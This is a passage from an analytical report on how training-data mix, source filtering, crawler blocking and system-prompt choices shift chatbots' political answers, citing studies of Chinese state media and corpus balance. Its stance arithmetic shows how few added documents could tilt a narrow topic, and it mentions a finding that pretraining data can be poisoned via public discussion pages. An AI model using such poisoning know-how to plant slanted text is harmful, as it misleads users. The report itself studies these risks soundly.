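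The choice of which facts to add therefore affects what a model can answer, even if every fact is correct. Anthropic revised the Opus 5 prompt six days after the midterms and updated the list of its own models, but the published version contains no election results. With search off, Opus 5 could describe Anthropic's dealings with the Commerce Department but could not say who had won Congress. The Opus 4.7 prompt of the same date has neither the results nor the export notice, although that model's knowledge ends four months earlier than Opus 5's. The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also lacks the notice, but this omission makes sense because that model's knowledge runs to the end of June and covers most of the episode.

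There are innocent explanations for the choice. Customers were bound to ask why two products had disappeared, hundreds of election results wouldn't fit in a paragraph, and the prompt already refers people to web search for news. The public record is also incomplete. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt, used in some chats with search off, but not the versions used with search on. Other companies reveal less. Google and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models as of November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), so outsiders can't easily check which facts those companies supply.

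A live feed avoids some of these problems. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI promised to provide Associated Press vote counts for elections in the United States and Brazil from the autumn. The news agency determines the counts, but OpenAI still decides which countries' elections get a feed.

### Freezes chosen for political effect

None of the freezes described here is known to have been chosen for political effect. The closest documented case is a source filter, not a freeze: the line in Grok's prompt about ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump. Fortune reported that Babuschkin blamed the line on a former OpenAI employee who he said hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that he said Musk had no part in it.

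A training cutoff would be a clumsy way to slant a model's political answers. A developer could end its data collection just before a damaging report on a politician came out, but it would also lose everything else published afterwards, and the model could still find the report through a web search. A selective freeze would be more practical. For example, a developer could add one party's election wins to the system prompt within a day and leave out the other party's for weeks. Every statement in the prompt would be true, and the developer could blame each delay on workload.

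No one can tell from one missing election result whether a developer delayed an update deliberately or through neglect. If the same delay recurred across several elections, always to the same party's disadvantage, neglect would be a much less plausible explanation. Outsiders could look for that pattern if they had dated archives of system prompts.

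## How the mix of sources shifts political answers

In the invented example of the driving charge, two corpora leaned opposite ways because they ended on different dates and so held different proportions of text for and against the charge. A developer can also change those proportions without changing the end date, by adding, dropping or reweighting sources.

### From a share of text to a stance

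Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Suppose that a share p of the documents about a dam continue "the project was a" with "success", that the rest continue with "failure", and that the model gives "success" a probability of q. The average penalty is:

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

A language model's average training loss is smallest when the probability it gives to a claim (q) equals the share of training documents that make the claim (p). If 70% of the documents about a government's dam call it a success, a well-trained model should complete a sentence judging the dam that way about 70% of the time. Real models only approximate this, because they also generalise from text about other dams and other governments, and post-training then changes how they answer.

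Ceron and colleagues score a set of documents with the formula behind the driving-charge figures, in which S documents support a policy and O oppose it:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

Documents that take no position don't count toward the stance, so a small share of a corpus can matter a lot. If a topic has n documents that take a position, with a stance of s, and someone adds k supporting documents, the new stance is (ns + k) / (n + k). The table applies this formula to three invented topics, each evenly balanced at the start.

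| Documents taking a position (invented) | Stance before | Stance after adding 1,000 supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.83 |

The added documents make up the same tiny fraction of the whole corpus in each case. They would have little effect among, say, 200,000 documents about abortion, but would dominate what a model learns about a provincial governor. Languages with little text are vulnerable for the same reason, so the 17.8% state-media share of Uyghur web text is more worrying than the same number of articles would be in English.

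### State-scripted news in Chinese training text

China's central government directs newspapers, including commercial ones, to print some articles. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this text in training data. They started with 530,694 articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts, and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call both kinds "state-coordinated".

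The team compared these articles with about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. It counted two documents as a match when they shared enough five-word sequences to score at least 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Among pairs just above the threshold, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

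About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated text. The rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, but stayed close to the overall rate among documents about football and the weather. State-coordinated text is therefore concentrated on topics where it could affect a political answer.

A match means only a shared passage, though, and most of the matched documents are not reprints. Many are web pages that combine several items, so the share of state-written *words* must be lower than 24%. But the two collections contain only part of what the Chinese state writes, and matching cannot count the criticism that censorship kept off the web.

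Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who blocked the official sites would still collect most of this text. CulturaX had also been deduplicated, which evidently leaves partial copies in place.

### An experiment with Llama 2

Finding the text in a corpus doesn't show that it changes any answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had originally seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

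- one trained on scripted news;
- one trained on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- one trained on random Chinese web documents with little or no overlap with the state-coordinated text.

Every version then went through the same post-training, mostly in English. The team asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 without the extra pretraining. After only 6,400 scripted documents, the answer was judged more favourable almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference.

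All three kinds of text raised the rate, and scripted news raised it most. Some of the rise from 50% to 80% therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the gap between the three versions is a better measure of the scripts' effect. The rate measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose answers became only slightly more favourable on most questions could also score 80%.

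Some of the changes were still large. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on other state-controlled news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news also answered no and described China as "a democratic country".

This is the only one of the paper's six studies in which the researchers changed only the training text, so it is the one that supports a causal claim about data. The result held when the team repeated the study with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was weaker when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that later training in the same language can undo some of it. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

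The main reason for caution is that the scripted news came after everything else in pretraining. Text from late in pretraining usually influences a model more than earlier text, because later updates partly overwrite earlier ones. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so 6,400 of them total at most 3.3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the tokens used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. If a developer scattered those examples at random through trillions of tokens, the effect would almost certainly be far smaller. The team repeats this warning in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for general readers in Good Authority.

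Feng and colleagues' experiment with partisan news and Reddit posts has the same limitation, as does the comparison of Wikipedia with xAI's encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. But the encyclopedia comparison has the big advantage that both sets of text came from the same 52,304 articles, so they covered the same subjects but described them differently. Switching encyclopedias could largely erase or reverse the models' greater receptiveness to left-leaning users, so who writes the descriptions can matter even when the topics stay the same.

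### The same question in Chinese and English

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude on a different mix of sources, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of the mix's effect in the models' answers. They had found that commercial models could complete some distinctive state-coordinated phrases, which suggests that the models had trained on them. If answers in Chinese draw mainly on Chinese text, questions about China should get more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

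The team put 70 such questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, then compared the answers. They saw both answers in the same language, so they could not tell which was originally in Chinese. On average, 75.3% of them picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable. For 191 questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

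The researchers also ran a larger test with a language model as the judge. The two bigger models showed a wider gap than the two smaller ones:

| Model | Answers about China more favourable in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Questions from real users, including 822 from logs of ChatGPT conversations, gave the same pattern.

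This language experiment shows that asking in Chinese makes the answers more favourable, but not why. State media could be the reason, but people writing in Chinese may be more positive about China than people writing in English, whether or not state media influenced them. The company's post-training may also differ between languages. The control questions rule out a general tendency to be more complimentary in Chinese. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which could reflect either state media or ordinary Chinese opinion.

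Search may widen such gaps. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that a system's answers in different languages diverge further when it retrieves state media written for foreign audiences.

### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media were behind the Chinese result, other countries with controlled media should show a similar result. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

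The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was the more favourable of the two. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. Answers to questions about the United States and China, asked in the same languages, did not follow this pattern, so it isn't explained by some languages producing more favourable answers about everything.

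This is still a correlation across 37 countries. Countries with little press freedom differ from Norway and Denmark in many other ways, including wealth and how much text their languages contribute to the web. The researchers concede that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains the results of all six. That seems reasonable for the direction of the effect, but the studies don't estimate how much of the gap in any commercial model comes from state media.

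Peer review took almost a year and a half, and nearly all the models in the paper had been retired by the time it came out, so the researchers repeated the main audits on current ones. Good Authority shows the same clear pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries and reports that the findings also hold for newer models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to one generation of models, though the repeat is no stronger evidence of causation than the original audits. The researchers have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence chatbots this way in the past.

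### Evidence that post-training matters more

Bladon and Bent's conclusion in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026) seems to contradict all this. They compared seven open models, each from a different company, before and after post-training. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries around to cancel out any effect of the order.

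Bladon and Bent scored answers in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in a country's favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China before post-training and +2.91 after it. The first score is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, even though they describe the model's pretraining data as mainly Chinese. Six of the seven models were close to neutral before post-training, which moved six of the seven in the direction expected from the developer's home country.

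Qwen did not side with China before post-training, which suggests that training on a lot of Chinese text is not enough to make a model do so. But the headline scores come from English prompts about invented clashes, whereas Waight and colleagues asked about Chinese leaders and institutions. Bladon and Bent also accept that the untuned models may have leanings that a forced choice does not reveal.

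Their figures for Chinese prompts offer weak evidence of this. All seven untuned models shifted towards China when the same scenarios were in Chinese. Two of these results are doubtful, because Mistral's model hardly ever gave a valid answer and Zhipu's may already have had some post-training. The other five shifted by 0.17 on average, which multiplies the odds in China's favour by about 1.2. This small effect is in the direction Waight and colleagues would predict, but the wording may have contributed to it, because the Chinese translations imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency.

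All three versions of Llama 2 received the same post-training, so post-training can't explain that result. It could explain a good part of the gaps in the commercial models, where nobody outside the companies can hold it constant.

### The political balance of open corpora

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples from the training corpora of three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. They also examined Olmo 3's post-training data. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with a rule for settling disagreements.

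| Training data | Documents examined | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, later pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
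| Olmo 3, preferences | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

In every case, more than 90% of the documents were neutral. The two highest ratios come from post-training data, which contains few right-leaning documents. The ratios for the large corpora range from 1.66 to 2.55.

These ratios depend on the labels being right. In a test on 2,923 news articles with labels from human annotators, the software found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. When it did apply a label, it was correct 80% of the time for the right and 83% for the left. Multiplying each count by the share of correct labels and dividing by the share found gives a correction factor:

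(0.83 / 0.59) / (0.80 / 0.75) = 1.32

This would raise the ratio for Olmo 3's main corpus from 1.77 to about 2.3. Ceron and colleagues likewise warn that they may have undercounted left-leaning text.

But the correction assumes that a web corpus resembles the test, and it doesn't. About 39% of the test articles were neutral, compared with 94% of the documents in the Olmo 3 sample, so there are far more neutral documents to mislabel. If one document in every hundred is neutral but has a political label, and those mistakes are split evenly between left and right, the true left-to-right ratio is 3.34 / 1.67 = 2.0. If they are all on the left, it is 2.84 / 2.17 = 1.3. The published range, 1.73 to 1.82, reflects only sampling error, not mislabelling. The finding that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones looks fairly safe, because overturning it would take about 1.7 mistakes per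 hundred documents, all on the left. The exact ratio is much less certain, and it also depends on where the centre is, which the labelling instructions set by defining left and right by American party positions.

The team's second check used the publishers' web addresses. In the three corpora that record them, 80% to 86% of the documents from outlets with a known leaning came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) count as left-leaning. The corpora mostly reflect which American news sites are popular.

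### What eight issues can show

The correlation of 0.88 between training text and model answers rests on two sets of scores. For the text, Ceron and colleagues had a language model label documents as supporting or opposing eight broad policies, and applied the stance formula. For a model m and a policy p, they averaged its responses to the relevant statements from voting-advice websites:

stance(p, m) = (1 / |Jₚ|) Σ aₚⱼ rₘⱼ

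Here Jₚ is the set of statements about the policy, rₘⱼ is the model's response to statement j on a scale from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree), and aₚⱼ indicates whether agreeing with j counts for or against the policy.

The 0.88 correlation is an average over seven comparisons, five of which involve versions of Olmo 3. For Falcon 2 the correlation is also 0.88, but with only eight data points the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, the estimate is 0.66, but the true correlation could be zero.

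The choice of issues is also a problem. The team classes support for four of the policies as left-wing and support for the other four as right-wing. The following scores use the published counts for RefinedWeb.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Support is left-wing* | | | |
| Environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
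| Expanded welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| *Support is right-wing* | | | |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

A hypothetical model could lean left by the same amount on every policy, scoring 0.5 on each of the first four and −0.5 on each of the last four. Its scores would not reflect how opinion in the text differs between migration and the economy, but their correlation with RefinedWeb would still be 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon 2's.

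We would expect a correlation of this size if the text and the model both lean left overall, so it is weak evidence that a model follows its training text issue by issue. Reversing the signs of the four right-wing policies before calculating the correlation would remove the general lean and test whether the model follows the text on individual issues.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match would not establish the cause. Their study is more realistic than the Llama 2 experiment because it covers whole training corpora, with documents in their usual proportions.

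### How large a change has to be

The same paper found that the stances of the four pretraining corpora point in the same direction on all eight issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. The correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile is 0.997, well above what a shared leftward lean alone would produce. The stances did vary in strength, most consistently on foreign policy and economic liberalism.

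The overall similarity makes sense because removing spam, short pages and duplicates takes out documents on both sides of an argument. The balance can therefore stay about the same even after cuts as heavy as those for Olmo 3.

By contrast, a change aimed at one side can shift the stance by altering a small share of documents. In the RefinedWeb sample, 234 documents support restrictive migration policy and 280 oppose it. Adding 46 supporting documents, about one for every 4,200 of the sample's 194,335 documents, would bring the stance to zero. Deleting a sixth of the opposing documents would do the same. Reaching a clearly restrictive stance of 0.5 would require adding 606 supporting documents, or 0.3% of the sample. In a corpus of a billion documents, these additions would be roughly 240,000 and 3.1 million. Reweighting existing documents on that scale would be much easier than writing new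 ones.

A few hundred documents could be enough to shift a model's answers about a single politician or a local scandal. A measure based on eight broad policies would miss this change, so corpora that look similar on those policies may still differ on narrower subjects.

Document counts are only a rough guide to what a model learns. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it publishes a large amount of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is mostly confined to one country. Government scripts meet the first two conditions almost by design. A newspaper's commentary pages would probably influence a model less per article, because their many writers disagree. Outsiders may also be able to add text to the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*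 (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that planting material through public discussion pages is a feasible attack on pretraining data.

The missing experiment is to train a set of small models from scratch, with one side's documents mixed in at random as 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the text on a topic, and then give every model the same post-training. Waight and colleagues ruled out training many large models this way because of the cost, but the DatedGPT series suggests that a small version is feasible. It would show how much of the Llama 2 effect remains when the added text is spread through training instead of coming last.

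## Who decides which sources are left out

Publishers, governments and the compiler of an old list of offensive words can all change the balance of a corpus, as developers can, by keeping text out of it. They often do this without considering how a chatbot will later answer political questions.

### Publishers that block crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A website can use a public file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these requests.

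IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, publishes a live count of which AI crawlers 504 publishers block in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Of these publishers, 41.3% block Common Crawl's crawler, 38.1% block OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and about half block no AI crawler. Blocking is more common among big sites. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler.

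Politically centrist sites block GPTBot more often than sites on the left or right, by two measures, but only one of them shows much difference between left and right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti first checked 3,668 outlets against the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. They found that 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. They also checked about 15,200 websites that Ronald Robertson and colleagues had scored in 2018 by the party registration of the Twitter users who shared them. Of these, 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one.

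The pattern has many exceptions. Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report allowed every crawler in Tobitt's list, but so did The Independent and Politico. The New York Post and the Daily Mail blocked them all.

A site's reliability makes a bigger difference to whether it blocks AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. This study also relies on Media Bias/Fact Check, so it is not fully independent of the first one.

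Suppose a corpus took equal amounts of text from neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, then lost text from each group at the rate that group blocks GPTBot. The more noticeable effect would be the loss of neutral reporting, which would fall from 33% to 19% of the corpus. The balance between left and right would also shift, from zero to about 0.09 in the right's favour on the stance scale from −1 to 1.

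The change is also gradual, because a block doesn't delete older copies. In FineWeb-Edu, an open training dataset, over 20% of the text collected from the web before 2024 came from pages that, by August 2025, Common Crawl was no longer allowed to crawl. Each block in effect gives a newspaper its own training cutoff, so a model could be trained on much of a newspaper's coverage of the 2020 election and none of its coverage of 2024.

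Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They don't claim that blocking caused this. Their discussion also gives much larger increases between the periods before and after 2023, of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, so the direction of the change is more believable than any of the figures for its size.

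### Blocklists of websites and words

Developers usually discard some websites before examining any of their text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one of the corpora that Ceron and colleagues sampled. Its creators screened websites with a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in web addresses. They also left out Wikipedia because they expected model developers to add it from a separate collection. A model can therefore be trained on a source that its web corpus leaves out.

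Word lists filter pages by the text they contain. Google's C4 dataset, built from a 2019 crawl, left out every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep a search engine from suggesting rude phrases. It included "sex", so the filter removed any law report that mentioned sex discrimination even once.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the word blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion), probably because long documents have more chances to contain a listed word. Long texts such as court rulings and parliamentary debates are therefore more likely to be removed.

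Only 31% of a sample of the excluded documents fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics, and the exclusions included legislative discussions of same-sex marriage. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The software that identified these dialects was trained on tweets, so the exact rates for web pages are doubtful, but the gap is very large. Dodge and colleagues did not test whether the list changed any model's political answers.

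### How a quality score becomes a cut

Newer corpora rely more on classifiers, programs that score each page for quality. To build FineWeb-Edu, a team at Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate about half a million pieces of text from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team then trained a much smaller model to imitate those ratings, used it to score the rest of FineWeb, and kept everything that got at least 3. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens remained. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, about four times as many.

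A high threshold can also turn a small difference in style into a large difference in representation. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, the share of documents that pass a threshold t is:

share kept = 1 − Φ((t − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose equal numbers of documents support and oppose a tariff, but supporters publish more reports and opponents more personal posts, so that the supporters' documents score 0.2 points higher on average. The spread is 0.8 for both, and all the numbers are invented.

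| | Average score | Kept at threshold 2 | Kept at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for the tariff | 1.3 | 19.1% | 1.7% |
| Documents against the tariff | 1.1 | 13.0% | 0.9% |
| Stance of the remaining text | | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The text was evenly balanced before filtering, and nobody chose a side.

A gap of 0.2 points is plausible. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, the rewriting moved about 5% to 7% of documents over the threshold of 3. Rewriting propaganda in an encyclopedic style could therefore help it pass the filter.

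The best evidence about whose writing scores well concerns an older filter, the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It favoured pages that resembled books, Wikipedia and articles popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from bigger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. For example, a 17-point rise in the percentage of adults with degrees went with a rise of one percentage point in the average score.

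Scores were also higher in Democratic-leaning counties. This is a raw correlation, and the main regression doesn't include how counties voted, so the pattern may just reflect differences between urban and rural areas.

Two other results seem more relevant to political answers. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, so this filter would have raised the share of political text. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got the same range of scores, so a classifier like this can keep a well-written false story about an election while removing a teenager's account of her town.

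Quality filters do not reliably remove hateful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most of the harmful sentences remained after filtering.

Developers choose among classifiers mainly by how well the resulting models perform. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small open model, reports training test models on 350 billion tokens each from FineWeb-Edu and from DCLM, a filtered corpus with more conversational text. The developers chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM because it did well on tests of school subjects and common sense. They did not choose it on political grounds, but it affects how much informal argument the training data contains.

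Some evidence suggests that filtering has a small overall political effect. Ceron and colleagues describe Olmo 3's later pretraining data as more heavily filtered than its main corpus, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was similar in both. The two datasets also draw on different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Still, it suggests that an effect like the one in the tariff example is more likely on a narrow topic than across politics as a whole.

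### Licensing deals

A developer can pay for text that publishers would otherwise block. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers but refused other companies'. The researchers attribute this to licensing agreements. These newspapers don't share a political leaning, but two chatbots could still have different newspapers in their training data because only one developer had signed a contract.

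Outsiders can't see much of what the contracts allow because, according to FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, non-disclosure agreements cover the deals. That makes robots.txt one of the few public clues, though not a very good one. In January 2026 Tobitt listed the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post among the sites blocking every AI crawler checked, including OpenAI's. The sites may have changed their files between the two checks, or the checks may have differed. A publisher can also send articles directly to a developer without giving any crawler permission.

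Some deals concern search more than training. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* reports that the publisher Axel Springer agreed to let OpenAI use news from its sites to answer users' questions. That could put Axel Springer's articles into today's answers without changing the model. In training, the effect of licensed text depends on how many times the developer repeats it, which companies don't publish. No study seems to have measured whether any of these deals changed a political answer.

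### China's 5% rule

Chinese regulators set explicit limits on sources. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting from a source, a company must check a random sample of the source's content. If more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. The company must check again after collection and discard any source that fails. A source can be a website, a data supplier or a whole open dataset.

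The standard lists 29 risks that count towards the 5%. Some, such as promoting terrorism or infringing copyright, would be familiar anywhere. Others are political, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and "harming the national image". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft companion standard on training data. The translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, describes the draft's idea of safety as including censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

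If 6% of a Taiwanese newspaper's articles break the rules, a company that strictly applies this standard excludes the whole newspaper, including its weather and football reports. If only 4% do, the company may collect the newspaper and then filter out individual articles.

Chance also affects whether a newspaper near the threshold passes, because the standard sets no minimum sample size. With a sample of 100 articles, a newspaper with 6% prohibited content would pass about 44% of the time. A cautious company can avoid the risk by not trying to use such newspapers.

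Companies must then filter everything they have collected. In the standard's suggested assessment, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 or more items must pass a manual check, and at least 98% of a larger sample must pass an automated one. Companies that use sources from outside mainland China, including those from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine them "reasonably" with domestic ones, but the standard gives no ratio.

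The 5% rule had already appeared before 2025 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. In its introduction to the final standard, CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so quickly.

Even full compliance would be hard to detect in a model's answers, because the same standard also requires companies to test what their models generate and make them refuse certain questions, and it suggests safety training. If a Chinese chatbot avoids criticising the government, these measures may explain it better than the missing sources do. Waight and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that training on more state-approved text produces answers more favourable to the government, but the researchers added such text and did not apply the 5% rule.

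### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Most developers say they filter for reasons of quality, cost or law, but Elon Musk has openly described a plan to change a corpus because of its content. On 20 June 2025 he announced that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train Grok again on the result (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge*). He had previously complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*).

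Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025) reports that he also asked users to send in "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but, in his view, true. This would select material partly for being controversial, which is a strange way to correct many errors.

Rewriting documents can shift a corpus more than deleting the same number. If 500 documents support a policy and 500 oppose it, deleting 100 of the opposing ones moves the average stance from 0 to 0.11, on a scale from −1 (all oppose) to 1 (all support). Rewriting those 100 to support the policy moves it to 0.20. Rewriting also leaves the corpus the same size, so someone counting documents by topic or web address might not notice the change.

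There seems to be no public evidence that xAI has carried out the full plan. The known steps are the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt and the creation of Grokipedia. Training Qwen3-8B on Grokipedia changed the model's political behaviour, but that doesn't show what xAI used to train Grok.

### Which exclusions change answers

Researchers have measured what blocklists and quality classifiers remove from the corpus. They have also measured which sites block crawlers and, less conclusively, how the corpus has changed since. Nobody seems to have trained matching models with and without one of these exclusions and compared their political answers. The experiments that did change answers added or substituted political text. Removing a source may have a smaller effect, or a larger one if it was the only newspaper covering a province.

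The effects of blocking are better documented for search. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) tracked which of 8,082 news sites blocked AI services' search and retrieval crawlers over four years, and when. The pool of sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less factual and more right-leaning on average, because reliable centrist and left-leaning publishers were the most likely to block the crawlers. Few sites had blocked Claude's search crawlers, so the pool open to Claude changed much less.

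Blocking Perplexity cut a site's visits from Perplexity by 46% to 48%, compared with sites that had not blocked it. Most of the displaced visits went to other large sites, and the blocking site's political leaning had little influence on where they went.

Perplexity's referrals started to the left of ordinary search and moved right over time. In 2025 they averaged −0.41 on a scale from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), almost the same as the −0.43 for ordinary search. These figures describe the links people followed, not what Perplexity told them. Replacing one newspaper with another as a source might barely change an answer about a tax bill, or it might remove an objection that only the first newspaper had reported.

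## How political answers drift over time, and why

Researchers who ask chatbots the same political questions over weeks or months usually find that some answers change. It is much harder to find out why, because a provider can replace the training data, the post-training, the instructions and the search tool in a single release, and may announce only a new version number or nothing at all.

### Twelve models through the 2024 campaign

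For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions about the presidential election almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They built these from 573 base questions, asking each one plainly and in 21 variations, such as one that began with "I am a Republican". The study collected over 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

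Some of the questions had answers that campaign news shouldn't affect, such as how Joe Biden voted before 2024. Others had answers that could change with the news, such as which candidate voters trusted on the economy. Eight of the models couldn't search, so they could get news only if their provider changed something. The team also gave three of those eight a Google search tool and counted these versions as separate models.

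To compare free-form answers, the team converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It then measured how far each day's embedding (u) was from the average for that model and question (v):

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A distance of 0 means the two point the same way. The measure can show that an answer changed, but not whether it moved left or right.

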